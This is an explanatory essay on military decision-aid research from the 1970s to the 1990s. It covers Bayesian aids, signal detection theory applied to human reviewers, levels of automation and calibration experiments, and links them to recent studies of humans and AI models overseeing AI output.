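# What military decision-aid research from the 1970s to the 1990s learned about humans supervising automated advice

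## Who paid for the research and what the decision aids did

By the early 1960s, US defence agencies were paying psychologists and engineers to study how officers, intelligence analysts and equipment operators make judgements under uncertainty, and what happens when a computer advises them. The research grew into large programmes in the 1970s and continued into the 1990s. Most of it concerned decision aids, which are computer systems that provide information, rank options or recommend an action but leave the final decision to a person. That person, who must accept, change or reject the system's advice, is its supervisor. Someone who reviews an AI system's recommendations today has much the same job.

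The agencies paid for this research because commanders were receiving more data than they could combine. In *Development and Application of a Decision Aid for Tactical Control*, Levit, Alden and colleagues (1977) expected the Army's next automated systems to produce still more. A Navy task force commander took advice from about twenty staff officers, according to the Office of Naval Research's *Psychological Sciences Division FY 1976 Programs* (1976), and how he used them depended heavily on his own style. The psychologist Ward Edwards had already argued in *Nonconservative Probabilistic Information Processing Systems* (1966) that extra information would not solve the problem by itself. He observed that a copy of the enemy's battle plans would be ideal, but commanders mostly get plentiful reports on side questions and have to substitute quantity for quality. Computers could now combine such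 reports, project where a ship or an army would be next, and recommend a response.

Nobody in these programmes proposed to remove the officer. Martin Tolcott, who had headed the Navy office behind much of the research, explained why in a retrospective paper that Collyer (1992) printed in *The 27th International Applied Military Psychology Symposium*. Military organisations make particular people responsible for critical decisions, such as whether to engage the enemy. Tolcott considered even switching on an automatic engagement system to be a commander's decision.

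### Defence programmes and civilian money

The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), the Pentagon's agency for long-range research, started the Advanced Decision Technology Program with an order in August 1972. ARPA had become DARPA that year, but its contractors continued to use both names. *Decision Theory Research* (Kelly, Peterson and colleagues, 1974) records that Decisions and Designs, a firm in McLean, Virginia, received a $442,207 contract for the twenty-one months from October 1972. ARPA paid for the work, and the Office of Naval Research, which funds science for the Navy, monitored it.

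By 1976 ARPA had placed several research groups under Decisions and Designs as lead contractor. The firm ran case studies with defence staff. Ronald Howard at Stanford analysed decision models, while Edwards, by then at the University of Southern California, and Paul Slovic's group at the Oregon Research Institute ran experiments on judgment. A year later the principals included Howard Raiffa and Richard Meyer of Harvard, and Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff were working under the company Perceptronics (Decisions and Designs, Incorporated, *Advanced Decision Technology Program Annual Progress Report*, 1977).

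The programme accounted for a large share of the period's research on the psychology of judgment. *Behavioral Decision Theory* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1976), a review that ARPA also paid for, counted more than a thousand publications on decision making in five years and credited many of them to ARPA's programme. The programme's practical results are harder to assess. The contractor Decisions and Designs told its sponsor that pilot applications at the US European Command and in the Marine Corps had been considerably successful, but it was judging its own work. Slovic and colleagues were more guarded, writing that information about how well applied decision analysis performed was often proprietary and that the methods for evaluating it seemed poorly developed.

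The Navy funded a second programme, the Operational Decision Aids project, which the Office of Naval Research started in 1974. *An Investigation of Selected Alternative Decision Aids* (Walsh and Schechterman, 1979) described its purpose as building and testing aids for a task force commander and his staff, without tying them to particular hardware. In fiscal 1976 the project had ten contracts with nine organisations. Decisions and Designs, Stanford Research Institute and Integrated Sciences Corporation built aids. The University of Pennsylvania prepared a computer test bed, Analytics worked on measures of performance, and CACI studied how a commander's staff would have to change once the aids were introduced. One of the project's aids, for strike timing, was later tested in a controlled trial.

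Army work was more scattered. The Army Research Institute, the service's behavioural research body, commissioned an aid from Integrated Sciences and joined the Navy and the Air Force in funding a study that classified human tasks. In a separate trial, described in *Development and Application of Decision Aids for Tactical Control of Battlefield Operations*, Levit, Heaton and Alden (1977) had 25 experienced Army officers play a division's operations officer in a simulated command post with automated decision support.

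NASA, the civilian aeronautics and space agency, was a leading sponsor of the 1990s research on cockpit automation, including much of the work on complacency, which means checking an automated system too seldom and so missing its failures. The type of participant therefore doesn't show who funded a study, since some studies of pilots were civilian and military programmes often paid for experiments on students.

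### Edwards's probabilistic information processing

Edwards developed his best-known aid at the University of Michigan under Air Force contracts in the 1960s, before the ARPA programme existed. He started from a laboratory finding that people usually revise their opinions in the right direction as evidence arrives, but not far enough, which he called conservatism. So he had people judge each piece of evidence and a computer combine their judgments.

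The computer used Bayes' rule, the theorem of probability that gives the correct revision of a belief in the light of new data. For a hypothesis H and an item of data D, the rule is

P(H | D) = P(D | H) × P(H) / P(D)

Here P(H) is the probability of the hypothesis before the data arrive, P(D | H) is the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true, and P(D) is the overall probability of the data. With two rival hypotheses, it is easier to work in odds. The new odds equal the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under the other.

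The staff first list hypotheses that exclude one another and cover every possibility, then give each a starting probability. When a report comes in, a person judges only the likelihood ratio for that report, not what the enemy is doing. The computer multiplies the current odds by this ratio, and the new odds are the starting point for the next report. Edwards, Phillips and colleagues (1968) described this in *Probabilistic information processing systems* as a novel way of using men and machines together.

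Suppose one in ten fleet movements of a certain kind has led to an attack, while the other nine were exercises. One in ten is the base rate, the share of all cases in which an event occurs. The odds of attack start at 1 to 9. An analyst learns that fuel tankers have sailed with the fleet and judges this four times as probable before an attack as before an exercise. The odds become 4 to 9, a probability of about 31 per cent. The fleet then goes silent on the radio, which the analyst judges three times as probable before an attack. The odds rise to 12 to 9, or about 57 per cent.

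The example also shows two possible errors. The first is ignoring the base rate. An analyst who began at even odds would finish at 12 to 1, or 92 per cent. Maya Bar-Hillel, working within the ARPA programme, found that people often ignore base rates because they feel that the general frequency is irrelevant to the case at hand. The second error is double counting. Multiplying the two ratios is correct only if the analyst takes the first piece of evidence into account when judging the second. If fleets that take tankers along usually go silent anyway, the ratio for silence may be only 1.5, which makes the final probability 40 per cent.

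*A Study in Probabilistic Information Processing (PIP)* (Kaplan and Newman, 1963) reported an early test conducted under an ARPA contract. Eighteen undergraduates read reports of simulated nuclear explosions, located them on maps and inferred whether the enemy was aiming at military, industrial or civilian targets. In half of the sessions, they estimated the probability of each enemy strategy directly. In the other half, they estimated how probable each explosion's location would be under each strategy, and a computer used Bayes' rule to calculate the probabilities of the strategies. The students' unaided estimates and the computer's calculations both ended with the highest probability on the correct strategy, but the computer reached that answer sooner and with more certainty.

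Edwards then compared four systems in a much larger simulation of threat evaluation. He reported that his own was at least twice as efficient as the next best, and four or five times as efficient as one representing practice at the time. Efficiency here meant getting more certainty from the same data, but the simulation had no objectively correct odds to check that certainty against. A smaller laboratory task did have correct odds, and there his system roughly matched the theoretical optimum, sometimes overshooting it and sometimes falling short. This result is better evidence than the efficiency figures, because more extreme odds are an improvement only when the data justify them.

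Edwards also tested whether the people judging the evidence should see the computer's running total, and his results suggested that they should not. But Kelly and colleagues, who helped defence intelligence analysts prepare weekly forecasts of a general North Vietnamese offensive, concluded that analysts who could not see the resulting odds tended to give ratios that did not match their real opinions. The two results need not conflict. People who see the total can catch ratios they did not mean, but their judgments are no longer independent of the machine, and they may adjust the evidence to fit a conclusion they already hold.

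### From a probability to a recommendation

The computer can turn a probability into a recommendation once someone has put values on the outcomes. In the fleet example, suppose that raising the alarm before an exercise counts as a loss of 1 unit and failing to raise it before an attack counts as a loss of 4. If the probability of attack is p, raising the alarm has an expected loss of 1 − p and waiting has an expected loss of 4p. Raising the alarm therefore has the lower expected loss whenever p is above 20 per cent. The computer would advise waiting at the starting figure of 10 per cent and raising the alarm after the news of the tankers.

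Decisions and Designs built an aid of this type for the Navy project. It tracked signs of an anti-ship missile attack, displayed the changing probabilities and recommended a response when they crossed a threshold. In *Decision Analysis as an Element in an Operational Decision Aiding System*, Peterson, Randall and colleagues (1976) found that the thresholds varied markedly with the decision maker's attitude to risk. An officer could therefore receive advice based on trade-offs someone else had made long before the engagement. The team had experienced naval personnel try the aid in sessions of three to four hours and collected their opinions by questionnaire. The questionnaires measured whether officers found the concept acceptable, but not whether the aid improved their decisions.

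These aids gave people a different role from the one Edwards had planned. He divided decision making into thirteen functions. People were to recognise the problem, identify the options and judge the value of each outcome ahead of time, then weigh the evidence as it arrived. Machines were to combine these judgments and choose the act with the highest expected value. He listed no separate step for a person to review the machine's choice, but other experimenters added one. *An Application of Bayes Theorem as a Hypothesis-Selection Aid* reports an experiment with an eight-man team in which the commander saw computed probabilities in half of the trials and still gave his own estimate of the enemy's intentions.

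Researchers needed terms for how a supervisor uses the advice. Reliance is acting on a system's output, whether or not the output is correct. Overreliance is relying on a system more than its accuracy in the case at hand warrants, as when a commander acts on the 57 per cent without asking whether the analyst has counted the same news twice. Disuse is ignoring or switching off a system that would have improved the result. Researchers cannot tell these apart just by counting how often the supervisor agrees with the aid, since agreement is right when the aid is right. They also need to know how accurate the aid is. If it errs only once in every few hundred cases, the supervisor gets little practice in spotting errors.

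### Decision analysis, expert systems, displays

Tolcott dated the dominance of rational models to roughly 1955 to 1975. The usual method was decision analysis. An analyst draws a tree of choices, uncertain events and outcomes, and the decision maker supplies a probability for each event and a numerical value, or utility, for each outcome. The analyst then works back from the tips of the tree to calculate the expected utility of each choice, which is the sum of its possible utilities weighted by their probabilities. Kelly and Peterson (1975), in *Decision Theory Research*, described an analysis of whether to collect more intelligence before evacuating people from Cyprus. The analysis put the value of even a perfect report at no more than $360,000. The method suited planning and procurement, but it was too slow for battle and required numerical judgments that many officers found unnatural.

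In the 1980s, much of the effort shifted to expert systems, which apply rules drawn from specialists when matching data arrive. The Army's TACPLAN checked a planner's proposed course of action against such rules and reported problems and opportunities. The Air Force's TEMPLAR helped to select targets and weapons and to assign forces, and the planner could override any part of its plan. Psychologists had by then spent about twenty years documenting errors in unaided judgment, and some designers built aids that let users work in their own way while a second program checked for problems, such as an option rejected for one weakness despite large strengths elsewhere. Officers could now answer in familiar military terms. But flexible aids needed many inputs, and their rules covered only a narrow field, so Tolcott judged them fit for planning and training rather than for fast combat.

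The third phase put displays and automated calculation first. The Navy project had tried interactive graphics early. In an experiment reported by Walsh and Schechterman, sixteen people planned 24 air strikes through a field of ten enemy sensors, and guiding a search program on a screen improved their scores by an average of 29 per cent. The guided search also beat the same program running alone. From the mid-1980s, researchers turned to experienced people at work. Gary Klein found that fire commanders seldom compare options. They recognise a situation, recall what worked before and test it in their imagination, so they had little use for a machine that ranked alternatives. Two incidents in the Persian Gulf, one of which ended with the USS Vincennes destroying a civilian airliner, then helped bring about TADMUS, a Navy programme on tactical decisions under stress.

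Tolcott expected combat crews to use the simplest aids most, such as a Navy program that plotted the closest point of approach between two tracks and left the judgment to the officer. He was less sure about aids that learn. He wrote that users lose confidence in a system whose rules they do not understand, and he wanted any aid that could alter its own logic to display a warning whenever it did.

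## Theory of how much a human reviewer can add to an automated adviser

A decision aid is sometimes wrong, and the supervisor's job is to catch those errors. Signal detection theory, which psychologists adopted from communications engineering, provides a way to calculate how much a supervisor can improve on the aid alone. Hanover College's *Signal Detection Theory* traces one of the theory's first uses to radar operators in the Second World War, who had to decide whether a spot on a crude screen was an aircraft or noise.

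### Hits, false alarms and the threshold

For someone reviewing automated advice, the signal to detect is a wrong recommendation. Objecting to one is a hit, and accepting one is a miss. Objecting to a correct recommendation is a false alarm. The hit rate is the share of wrong recommendations the reviewer objects to, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct recommendations the reviewer objects to.

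The theory assumes that every recommendation leaves the reviewer with some amount of doubt. Wrong recommendations produce more doubt on average, but the two groups overlap. The reviewer objects whenever the doubt passes a certain level, the response threshold (many authors call it the criterion). A reviewer who lowers the threshold gets more hits and more false alarms together. To get more hits without more false alarms, the reviewer has to become better at telling wrong advice from right. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", measures that ability as the distance between the average doubt in the two groups, in standard deviations. If doubt follows a bell curve of the same width in both groups, then

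d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the hit rate, F is the false-alarm rate, and z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. A reviewer who guesses has a d′ of zero.

Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000), in *Fuzzy signal detection theory*, pointed out that the same two measures apply to a person, a machine or the pair working together. A plain accuracy score combines them. If an aid is right 98 per cent of the time, a reviewer who accepts all its advice without reading it also scores 98 per cent.

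### A thousand recommendations

Suppose an aid makes 1,000 recommendations, each a choice between two actions, and 20 of them are wrong. A reviewer objects to 70 per cent of the wrong ones and 10 per cent of the right ones. If every objection reverses the advice, the reviewer corrects 14 errors, misses 6 and creates 98 new ones from the 980 right recommendations. That makes 104 wrong decisions, compared with 20 from the aid alone.

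The reviewer has a real ability to spot errors, with a sensitivity of about 1.8, but seven in eight objections are still mistaken because the aid is rarely wrong. Before any objection, the odds that a recommendation is wrong are 1 to 49. An objection is seven times as likely when the advice is wrong as when it is right, so it raises those odds to 1 to 7. With these hit and false-alarm rates, reversing the advice whenever the reviewer objects reduces errors only if the aid is wrong more than one time in eight.

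The reviewer can do better by objecting less. The best policy is to object only when the likelihood ratio, the strength of the reviewer's own evidence that the advice is wrong, exceeds

(probability of right advice ÷ probability of wrong advice) × (cost of a needless objection ÷ cost of a missed error)

If missing an error and objecting to a correct recommendation are equally harmful, this comes to 49. The reviewer in the example was objecting at a ratio of about 2. With the threshold raised to 49 and d′ still at 1.8, the reviewer would object to about three of the thousand recommendations, two of them wrong and one right. About 19 errors would remain. The exact figure depends on the far tails of the two bell curves, where real doubts may not follow the formula, but on any reasonable assumption the gain over having no reviewer is tiny.

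However, costs are often unequal, as in the fleet example. The table shows the best threshold for the same reviewer at three cost ratios.

| Cost of a missed error, relative to a needless objection | Hits (of 20) | False alarms (of 980) | Wrong decisions if every objection reverses the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2 | 1 | 19 |
| 25 times | 14 | 98 | 104 |
| 100 times | 18 | 300 | 302 |

The reviewer who looked so harmful has almost exactly the right threshold if a missed error does 25 times as much harm as a needless objection. If each needless objection counts as one unit of harm, the total is then 248 units with the reviewer and 500 without. At that threshold, the reviewer is worth having whenever a missed error does more than seven times as much harm as a needless objection. The error count alone therefore can't show whether a supervisor objects too much.

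*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a proposal for testing how well people work with AI, defines overreliance in the same way, as objecting too rarely given the stakes. It would counter the opposite fault, reflexive suspicion, by placing true but surprising statements alongside the planted errors and scoring both, because a test that counted only the errors caught would give full marks to someone who objected to everything.

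A real reviewer's sensitivity is difficult to measure when errors are rare, because even a thousand cases may contain too few errors to distinguish a mediocre reviewer from a very good one. A reviewer who catches 14 of 20 errors could have a true hit rate anywhere from about 46 to 88 per cent, and so a d′ from about 1.2 to 2.5.

### When an objection starts a second check

An objection can send the case to someone else for a second check instead of reversing the recommendation. If the second check is always right, it takes in 112 cases, corrects the 14 errors and keeps the 98 good recommendations, so only the 6 errors the reviewer missed remain. This requires eight checks for every error found.

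A second reviewer no better than the first adds much less. If the second reviewer judges independently, with the same rates, and the advice changes only when both object, the pair correct about 10 errors and create about 10 new ones. That leaves 20 errors, the same number as with no review. The second reviewer should use a different threshold from the first, because the advice is wrong in one in eight of the cases that reach the second reviewer, compared with one in fifty for the first. With the best threshold for those odds, about 16 errors remain.

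In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested a related arrangement on ten datasets containing more than 41,000 human decisions, with tasks ranging from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting faked videos. A person and an AI judged each case separately, and a second person broke the tie if they disagreed. In all ten datasets, this was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice before they decided, with an overall gain of about 4.5 percentage points. The team calculated the result by combining answers that people had already given unaided, so no one has yet shown that tie-breakers would perform as well if they knew their role.

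The same data show that people can be poor at judging advice. When the AI contradicted them, people kept their own answer 80 per cent of the time if the AI was wrong and 66 per cent of the time if it was right. Treated as a hit rate and a false-alarm rate, those figures give a d′ of only about 0.4. But the AI in these datasets was right just 77 per cent of the time. If an aid were right 98 per cent of the time and people were right 80 per cent of the time on their own, tie-breaking would leave about 46 errors in 1,000, compared with 20 for the aid alone, assuming all the judgments were independent. Tie-breaking would beat the aid alone only if people were right more than 87.5 per cent of the time.

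### Sorkin and Woods's alerted monitor

In the usual arrangement of the 1980s, an alarm system monitored an engine or a reactor, and a person investigated whatever set it off. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analysed this pair as a single detection system with two noisy channels, the automatic detector and the human monitor. The channels are partly correlated because a fault in a shared instrument can cause errors in both.

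Designers normally set an alarm's threshold to give the best balance of detections and false alarms when the alarm works alone. Sorkin and Woods showed that this setting is not the best one for the alarm and operator together. The earlier figures illustrate why if the 1,000 cases are treated as readings from a plant, 20 of which indicate faults. An alarm with a d′ of 1.8, set to make the fewest errors by itself, sounds three times and catches two faults. An operator who responds only to alarms never sees the other 18. If the same alarm is set to catch 14 faults, it also produces 98 false alarms and is far worse alone. But an equally sensitive operator can reject most of those false alarms and bring the total down to 16 errors, the same as the well-tuned second reviewer.

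More alarms also mean more work, and an operator with other duties may stop investigating them properly. Sorkin and Woods therefore found that the combined performance of operator and alarm depends heavily on how the operator responds to the alarm's setting, and they recommended considering the operator's workload when choosing that setting. Their analysis was mathematical, not experimental. It established that tuning the machine alone can go wrong, but each workplace would still have to measure how its operators react to more alarms.

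An ordinary alarm also discards information, because it sounds the same for a reading just over the threshold as for one far beyond it. In 1988 Sorkin, with Barry and Susan Kantowitz, proposed likelihood alarm displays, which indicate how probable the event is, for instance by colour or spoken wording. Suppose the odds of a fault before any warning are again 1 to 49. A mild warning with a likelihood ratio of 3 means a probability of about 6 per cent, while an urgent one with a ratio of 500 means about 91 per cent. An operator busy with another task could reasonably leave the first for a minute but respond to the second at once.

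How much this helps depends on whether people adjust to the warning as far as they should. Robinson and Sorkin suggested in 1985 that people move their threshold toward the aid's advice, but not far enough. This resembles the conservatism that Edwards had found twenty years earlier in how people revise their opinions. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) calls this insufficient adjustment a sluggish strategy and tests whether people use it.

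### Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels

Detection theory concerns whether the reviewer objects. The effect of an objection, or of silence, depends on how the designers have divided the work between human and computer. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) describes ten ways of dividing it.

| Level | Division of work |
|---|---|
| 1 | The person does the whole job up to handing it to the computer to carry out |
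| 2 | The computer helps by working out the options |
| 3 | The computer also suggests one option, which the person need not follow |
| 4 | The computer selects an action, and the person may or may not do it |
| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves |
| 6 | The computer selects an action and tells the person in time to stop it |
| 7 | The computer does the whole job and always reports what it did |
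| 8 | The computer does the whole job and reports only if the person asks |
| 9 | The computer does the whole job and decides whether to report |
| 10 | The computer decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to report |

Most of the aids in the military programmes sat between levels 2 and 4. The difference between levels 5 and 6 matters a good deal to a busy supervisor. Suppose a reviewer has no time to look at 100 of the 1,000 recommendations, and 2 of those 100 are wrong. At level 5 all 100 stall, including the 98 good ones, while at level 6 they all go ahead, including the 2 errors.

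Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on remotely operated undersea vehicles with mechanical arms. The Office of Naval Research sponsored Sheridan's work in this area, according to the Naval Ocean Systems Center, which was building such an arm for a free-swimming submersible. Fully autonomous robots were not feasible, so the practical approach was to have the computer run short routines, such as unscrewing a nut, while the operator did the planning. The scale is a small part of their 188-page report, which also covers tasks, control hardware, programming languages and models of the operator.

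Engineers later used the scale for much more. The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, concluded in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) that the services had wasted time and money defining levels of autonomy and turning them into development plans. The board objected that levels focus attention on the computer rather than on its work with the operator. They also imply that a vehicle stays at one level for a whole mission, when it may be steering itself while a person chooses every target. The board wanted the Pentagon to drop the levels and instead ask which tasks each person and computer should do, at each stage of a mission and each rank of command, and what drawbacks that choice would have elsewhere.

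The panel blamed this on developers, not Sheridan. It wrote that they had misread his scale, which was a vocabulary for describing what person and machine are doing at a given moment. (It traced the scale to work for NASA, although the 1978 report carries a Navy contract number.) Sheridan agreed that the levels had been misused, writing in 2018 that they were never meant as "a prescription for designing automation". *Unsafe At Any Level* (Canellas and Haga, 2020) quotes him in its attack on the levels that US regulators had adopted for self-driving cars. At Level 2 of that scheme the car steers and controls its speed, while the driver has to watch for hazards, judge when the automation cannot handle the situation and take over at once. Canellas and Haga argued that such a scheme gives people whatever the machine cannot do, regardless of whether a person can do it.

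Human-factors researchers have also disputed whether the levels predict anything. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), Jamieson and Skraaning noted that only four of the 18 experiments in the main pooled analysis had used participants other than students. In those four, and in their own study of licensed nuclear operators, they found little sign that the level of automation predicted performance, workload or awareness of the situation. Five studies are weak evidence against a theory, but these are the ones most like real work. Practitioners had reached similar conclusions. When a speaker at a drilling-industry workshop in 2014 asked whether anyone found the levels useful, no one said yes. Several airlines wrote policies around fixed levels and then abandoned them, because pilots combine the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other functions in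 ways that fit no single ranking.

David Kaber, whom Jamieson and Skraaning were answering, accepted that the predictions were imprecise. He defended levels of automation as convenient and as the best guidance designers then had, but wanted finer-grained versions. Endsley's *Situation awareness and the future of automation* keeps the idea but treats the level as one of several design choices, and the level can differ between functions and change during the work. Shneiderman (2020) rejected the single scale from human control to machine control, arguing that designers can aim for a great deal of both.

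The scale is defensible for the purpose Sheridan gave, because it makes a designer specify whether the person's silence counts as approval and whether the person will hear about an action before or after it happens. It does not predict how well anyone will supervise at a given level, and the evidence from complex workplaces gives no reason to use it for that.

### AI oversight as a detection task

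Recent researchers have returned to detection theory to study people who oversee AI. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to the detection of inaccurate and unfair outputs. Detections of inaccurate outputs are easy to score because someone can eventually establish whether a classification was correct, but scoring detections of unfair outputs first requires deciding what counts as unfair.

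*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) discusses an example from Langer and colleagues. An AI system picks 3 of 10 women and 4 of 10 men for interview, so the women's selection rate is 75 per cent of the men's. Under the supplier's standard in this example, that counts as a sign of unfairness. But the gap is a single person, and the overseer may reasonably attribute it to chance. Whether approving the list is a miss or a correct decision depends on whose standard applies, and measuring the overseer's sensitivity cannot settle that.

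Where the correct answer is clear, experiments can measure the rates that the 1,000-case example assumed. *EduPanel* (2026) reports a test in which experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts caught 44 per cent of the planted errors and objected to 10 per cent of the correct ratings, a d′ of about 1.1. They caught 55 per cent of the largest errors but 29 per cent of the smallest. They seldom revised their own ratings, even after marking the AI's output as doubtful, so a calculation that assumes every objection changes the decision would overstate both the benefit and the harm of their review.

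Many organisations now use a second AI model as the reviewer. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models in that role, using a distinction between sensitivity and threshold taken directly from the older research on human monitors. The models judged restaurant recommendations, half of which broke one of the customer's stated requirements, and were always shown the restaurant review that exposed the fault. The study varied how thoroughly the recommending system claimed to have checked its own work.

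The reviewing models caught at least 99 per cent of the errors at every level of detail, so confident accounts did not make them gullible. But longer accounts made some of them reject good work more often, and in the worst case the false-alarm rate rose from 58 to 96 per cent. Two of the five models, both from Anthropic, were barely affected. Labelling each piece of evidence with the restaurant it described reduced the problem but did not remove it. At the 2 per cent error rate of the earlier example, a reviewer with a 58 per cent false-alarm rate would object to 568 good recommendations to catch 20 bad ones, yet it would look nearly perfect in an evaluation that reported only the errors caught.

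The 1,000-case example also assumes that advice arrives in separate pieces, whereas AI agents carry out long tasks through many small actions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that a person cannot approve each action of such a system and must watch for exceptions instead, which requires a signal that separates bad actions from unusual ones. An overseer who responds to everything unusual will have a high false-alarm rate, however carefully he looks.

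### Attention

All these calculations assume that the reviewer's sensitivity is the same for every case. Suppose instead that the reviewer in the example examines half the recommendations and accepts the rest without examining them. The hit rate falls from 70 to 35 per cent and the false-alarm rate from 10 to 5 per cent. The formula now gives a d′ of about 1.3 and a higher threshold, although the reviewer judges the examined cases as well as before. The totals alone cannot distinguish a reviewer who examines cases but judges them poorly, and may need a better display or more training, from one who skips cases and may need fewer of them.

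It can even be sensible for a reviewer not to check. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) models this choice in a test where an AI reviewer could look up figures in company accounts, at a stated three minutes each, and a missed error lost ten hours. A full check took 27 minutes, so it saved time overall only if more than 4.5 per cent of drafts contained an error. At the 2 per cent rate in the example, checking 1,000 drafts fully would take 450 hours and save 200. The reviewer caught 32 per cent of defective drafts after one look-up and 100 per cent after nine. The test involved no people, who may not weigh their time so dispassionately, but it shows that a reviewer's hit rate depends partly on how much effort the reviewer chooses to make.

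The number of cases and the time available can affect how many of an automated adviser's errors a human reviewer catches. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for planning human oversight, gives the example of an overseer who checks an AI system's assessments of job applicants. It lists the volume of applicants and the shortage of time as reasons why failures could go unnoticed. A detection model can account for the resulting drop in the reviewer's hit rate only after someone has measured it.

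The basic model also omits time on the job. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter from the US National Academies, links modern monitoring to the surveillance problems of the Second World War, because automation has turned operators from active controllers into something closer to executives who watch a process run. In experiments with automation that rarely fails, people in this role have often missed the failures that did occur. Detection theory can describe their hit rate in the first ten minutes and in the last ten, but the formula for d′ does not predict how far the rate will fall in between.

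## Experiments on how well people judge their own certainty

The detection calculations assume that a reviewer can judge how strong the evidence against a recommendation is, and Edwards's system relied on analysts to do the same. In the 1970s and early 1980s, psychologists working for ARPA and the Navy tested how well people can put a number on their own certainty.

A person's stated probabilities are well calibrated if they match how often the person is right. For example, 80 per cent of the statements given a probability of 80 per cent should prove true. The person is overconfident if fewer do and underconfident if more do. Discrimination is a separate skill, the ability to give higher probabilities to statements that prove true than to those that prove false. It is close to sensitivity in detection theory.

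A person can have good calibration without good discrimination, or the reverse. In *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, Stone and Opel (2000) give the example of a doctor who always puts the chance that a newborn is a boy at 50 per cent. The doctor is almost perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination. The same is true of a reviewer who gives every recommendation from a 98 per cent accurate aid a 98 per cent chance of being right.

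### The Brier score

The usual measure of probability judgments is the Brier score, which dates from 1950. Each outcome counts as 1 if the statement was true and 0 if it was false. The score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Someone who is 90 per cent sure scores 0.01 when right and 0.81 when wrong, and someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25.

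The score mixes several things, and in 1973 Allan Murphy found a way to separate them. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), in *Calibration of Probabilities*, a review for DARPA, give his formula for questions where people choose an answer and then state how sure they are:

Brier score = c(1 − c) + Σ nₜ(rₜ − cₜ)² / N − Σ nₜ(cₜ − c)² / N

Here N is the number of judgments and c is the share that were right. Group t contains the nₜ judgments with stated probability rₜ, and cₜ is the share of them that were right. The first term depends only on the base rate, which here is c. (For forecasts of rain, the base rate is how often it rains.) The second term measures miscalibration and is zero for a perfectly calibrated person. The third measures discrimination and is subtracted, so better discrimination lowers the score.

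In *The Effects of Gender and Instructions on Calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1981) gave participants instructions that used two imaginary people, Paul and Baruch, to show how this works.

| Stated probability | Answers given by each | Paul's right answers | Baruch's right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 | 15 | 18 |
| 60% | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| 70% | 10 | 7 | 8 |
| 75% | 20 | 15 | 13 |
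| 90% | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 100% | 20 | 20 | 16 |
| Total | 100 | 72 | 72 |

Paul and Baruch know the same amount, so each has a base-rate term of 0.72 × 0.28, or 0.2016. Paul's calibration term is zero and his discrimination term is 0.0351, which gives him a score of 0.1665. Baruch's terms are 0.0180 and 0.0111, which give him a score of 0.2085. Baruch would have done better, scoring 0.2016, if he had said 72 per cent every time.

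Baruch's average stated probability is also 72 per cent. He is underconfident when he thinks he is guessing and overconfident when he feels certain. These errors cancel out, so comparing his average confidence with his average accuracy would not reveal either one. Someone with his record could correct his numbers by reading his "100 per cent" as 80 and his "50 per cent" as 60. That would remove the calibration term and lower his score to 0.1905, but the score would still be worse than Paul's because relabelling cannot improve how well Baruch separates his right answers from his wrong ones.

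### Overconfidence and difficulty

Apart from weather forecasters, most people in the studies that Lichtenstein and colleagues reviewed were poorly calibrated, usually because they were overconfident. Perceptronics' *The Psychology of Confidence*, the final report on a later Navy contract, describes a typical result in which people were 80 per cent confident on average and got 65 per cent of answers right. People who said they were completely certain might be right 80 per cent of the time.

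People judged their certainty even less accurately when they gave ranges. Experimenters asked them for a low and a high figure for a quantity, such as the number of Warsaw Pact troops in Czechoslovakia, chosen so that the true value had only a 2 per cent chance of falling outside the range. Between 20 and 50 per cent of the true values fell outside.

In experiments, people who report 90 per cent certainty are typically right about 75 per cent of the time. An error of this size can change a decision. Suppose a needless objection does four times as much harm as a missed error, so a reviewer should object only when more than 80 per cent sure that the advice is wrong. A reviewer with this degree of overconfidence would object when 90 per cent sure, even though the chance that the advice was wrong would be only about 75 per cent.

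People are most overconfident on hard questions, less so on easier ones, and underconfident on very easy ones. They feel surer when they know more, but not by the right amount. This may explain the apparent conflict between overconfidence and the conservatism that Edwards found, where people drew too little certainty from evidence. If confidence responds too weakly to the strength of the evidence, people will be underconfident when the evidence is strong and overconfident when it is weak.

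Weather forecasters were a notable exception. American forecasters began to attach probabilities to their predictions of rain in 1965, and when they gave a 70 per cent chance, it rained very close to 70 per cent of the time. Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, add racetrack bettors and experienced bridge players to the list of well-calibrated groups, and point out that all of them get timely feedback. Feedback may help explain their calibration, but these groups also judge the same kind of event repeatedly. For forecasts of quantities such as tomorrow's high temperature, the 1976 review could not determine whether the forecasters' skill came from training, experience, special instructions or the nature of what they were predicting.

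One objection to the laboratory results was that participants had not understood the scale. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff tested this in 1981 with 71 people, who answered 200 questions such as whether the spleen filters blood or lymph. About half received the usual short instructions. The others received three typed pages that explained calibration and included the tables for Paul and Baruch. The longer instructions made no difference. All but five participants were overconfident, and only six were "pretty well calibrated" by the researchers' standard. Men were slightly more confident than women but also knew slightly more of the answers, so men and women were equally overconfident.

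Another objection, raised in the 1976 review, is that a few misleading questions, such as whether potatoes come from Ireland or Bolivia, can make good calibration impossible. This is a reason to distrust small tests, but it does not explain the same pattern across hundreds of ordinary questions.

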